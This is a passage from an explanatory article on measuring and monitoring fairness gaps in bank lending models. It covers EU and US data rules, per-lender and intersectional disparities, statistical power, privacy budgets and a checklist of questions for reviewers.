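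The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the main conditions in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must also limit reuse of the data, protect them with state-of-the-art security and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The permission now also covers systems that are not high-risk, and companies that use AI systems as well as those that provide them.

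The deletion rule makes repeated checks harder, because the bank can't simply keep a list of customers' races for next year's check. It could keep the group totals and ask new applicants their race. Sex and age are not special categories under EU data protection law, so the bank can measure gaps between sexes and between age groups under the ordinary rules.

Xin and colleagues explain that US federal rules generally bar lenders from collecting race or ethnicity for credit other than mortgages, but require them to collect it for mortgages. A bank could therefore test its method of inferring race on its mortgage applicants before using it for credit cards, although the two sets of applicants may differ. For small-business loans, a separate requirement to collect data on owners has a first compliance date of January 1, 2028, according to KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and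 disparate impact liability*.

Federal pressure to measure these gaps has also weakened. Husch Blackwell, a law firm, reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted its proposal to remove disparate impact from its lending rules, despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The change took effect on July 21. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the law. If they don't, a lender that had stopped measuring these gaps would have no evidence to offer.

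### Gaps that averages hide

A model can meet a fairness target overall but miss it at every organization that uses it. Suppose two lenders of equal size share a model. One approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the other approves 40% of men and 60% of women. The overall gap in approval rates is zero, but the gap at each lender is 20 percentage points.

PUFFLE's main results use the overall figure. Corbucci and colleagues also plotted the disparity at each client and found that training to a target generally reduced it there too. But they acknowledge that PUFFLE cannot handle clients whose biases run in opposite directions, as in the example.

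Local gaps are also hard to measure. In the Dutch census data, each of the 150 clients had about 400 records. If a client had 200 men and 200 women and approved about half of each group, its measured gap would have a standard error of 0.05. Even if every client treated men and women the same, the measured gaps would average about 0.04 in absolute value.

An overall gap between two groups can also appear when no branch has one. Suppose one branch of the bank approves 70% of applicants from each group and another approves 30%. If 80% of the first group apply at the more generous branch and 80% of the second group apply at the stricter one, the bank approves 62% of the first group and 38% of the second. Differences in how either branch treats the two groups would not explain this disparity of 0.24, so the bank would have to ask why the branches differ and why people apply where they do.

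The same problem arises when people belong to several groups at once. If four groups are equal in size, and a model approves 60% of white men and Black women but 40% of white women and Black men, it has no disparity by sex or race alone. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* cites *Gender Shades*, which found accuracy gaps that appeared only in such combinations.

Checking every combination of characteristics can leave few people in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 4,400 test records would average 110 per combination. With a separate 95% interval for each combination, about two would look unusual by chance. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* describes a method by Cherian and Candès that accounts for testing many groups at once. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes measures based on hypothesis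 tests, which give builders a reason to collect more data on small groups. A bank can start with the combinations that its staff or customers have reason to worry about, and report the others as too small to judge.

### Measuring again after release

A model's disparity can grow over time even if the model doesn't change, whereas the privacy guarantee for its training data doesn't weaken. Suppose the bank's model approves 70% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones in both group A and group B. If 60% of group A's applicants and 50% of group B's are salaried, the approval rates are 54% and 50%, and the disparity is 0.04. If layoffs then cut group B's salaried share to 35%, its approval rate falls to 44% and the disparity rises to 0.10.

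How often the bank can usefully check depends on how many people apply from the smaller group. If 400 people from that group and 4,000 from the larger group apply each month, comparing two months would detect a rise of 0.05 about 30% of the time. Comparing two ten-month periods would detect a rise of 0.03 about 80% of the time, but many people would have received decisions by then. The bank could watch the monthly figures for a steady trend and do a full check once enough people have applied.

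Some events call for a new check straight away:

- a new version of the model, a different cut-off or a change in numerical precision
- a new product, region or advertising channel, which may attract different applicants
- a sudden change in the economy or in the mix of people applying

The bank can measure approval rates as soon as it makes its decisions. Measuring gaps in approval rates among people who would repay takes much longer, because the bank has to wait for borrowers to repay or default.

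Repeated checks can use little privacy budget if each covers only new applicants. Retraining on the old records uses more of those customers' budget. If the disparity has risen only slightly, the bank should therefore first check whether adjusting the cut-offs is lawful and would correct it.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

- **Targets:** the disparity target, the maximum ε and the lowest acceptable accuracy, with the reasons for each and the date the bank set it.
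- **Achieved disparity:** the measured gap with its interval, the number of people in each group and the amount of privacy noise. The results should include individual branches or lenders and the most important combinations of groups.
- **Source of the groups:** whether people reported their own group or the bank inferred it, and how often the inferred groups were wrong for people who had reported theirs.
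- **Coverage:** the share of each group that got an answer from the model, and the disparity after including everyone who did not.
- **Total privacy budget:** the total ε and δ, including tuning and fairness measurements, with the bank's record of how it set and spent them.
- **Version tested:** evidence that the bank tested the same model, cut-offs and numerical precision that it uses for real decisions.
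- **Next check:** when the bank will measure again, what would make it do so sooner, and what it will do if the model fails.
- **Approval:** who chose the operating point, which alternatives they saw, and who agreed to any loosening of the original targets.
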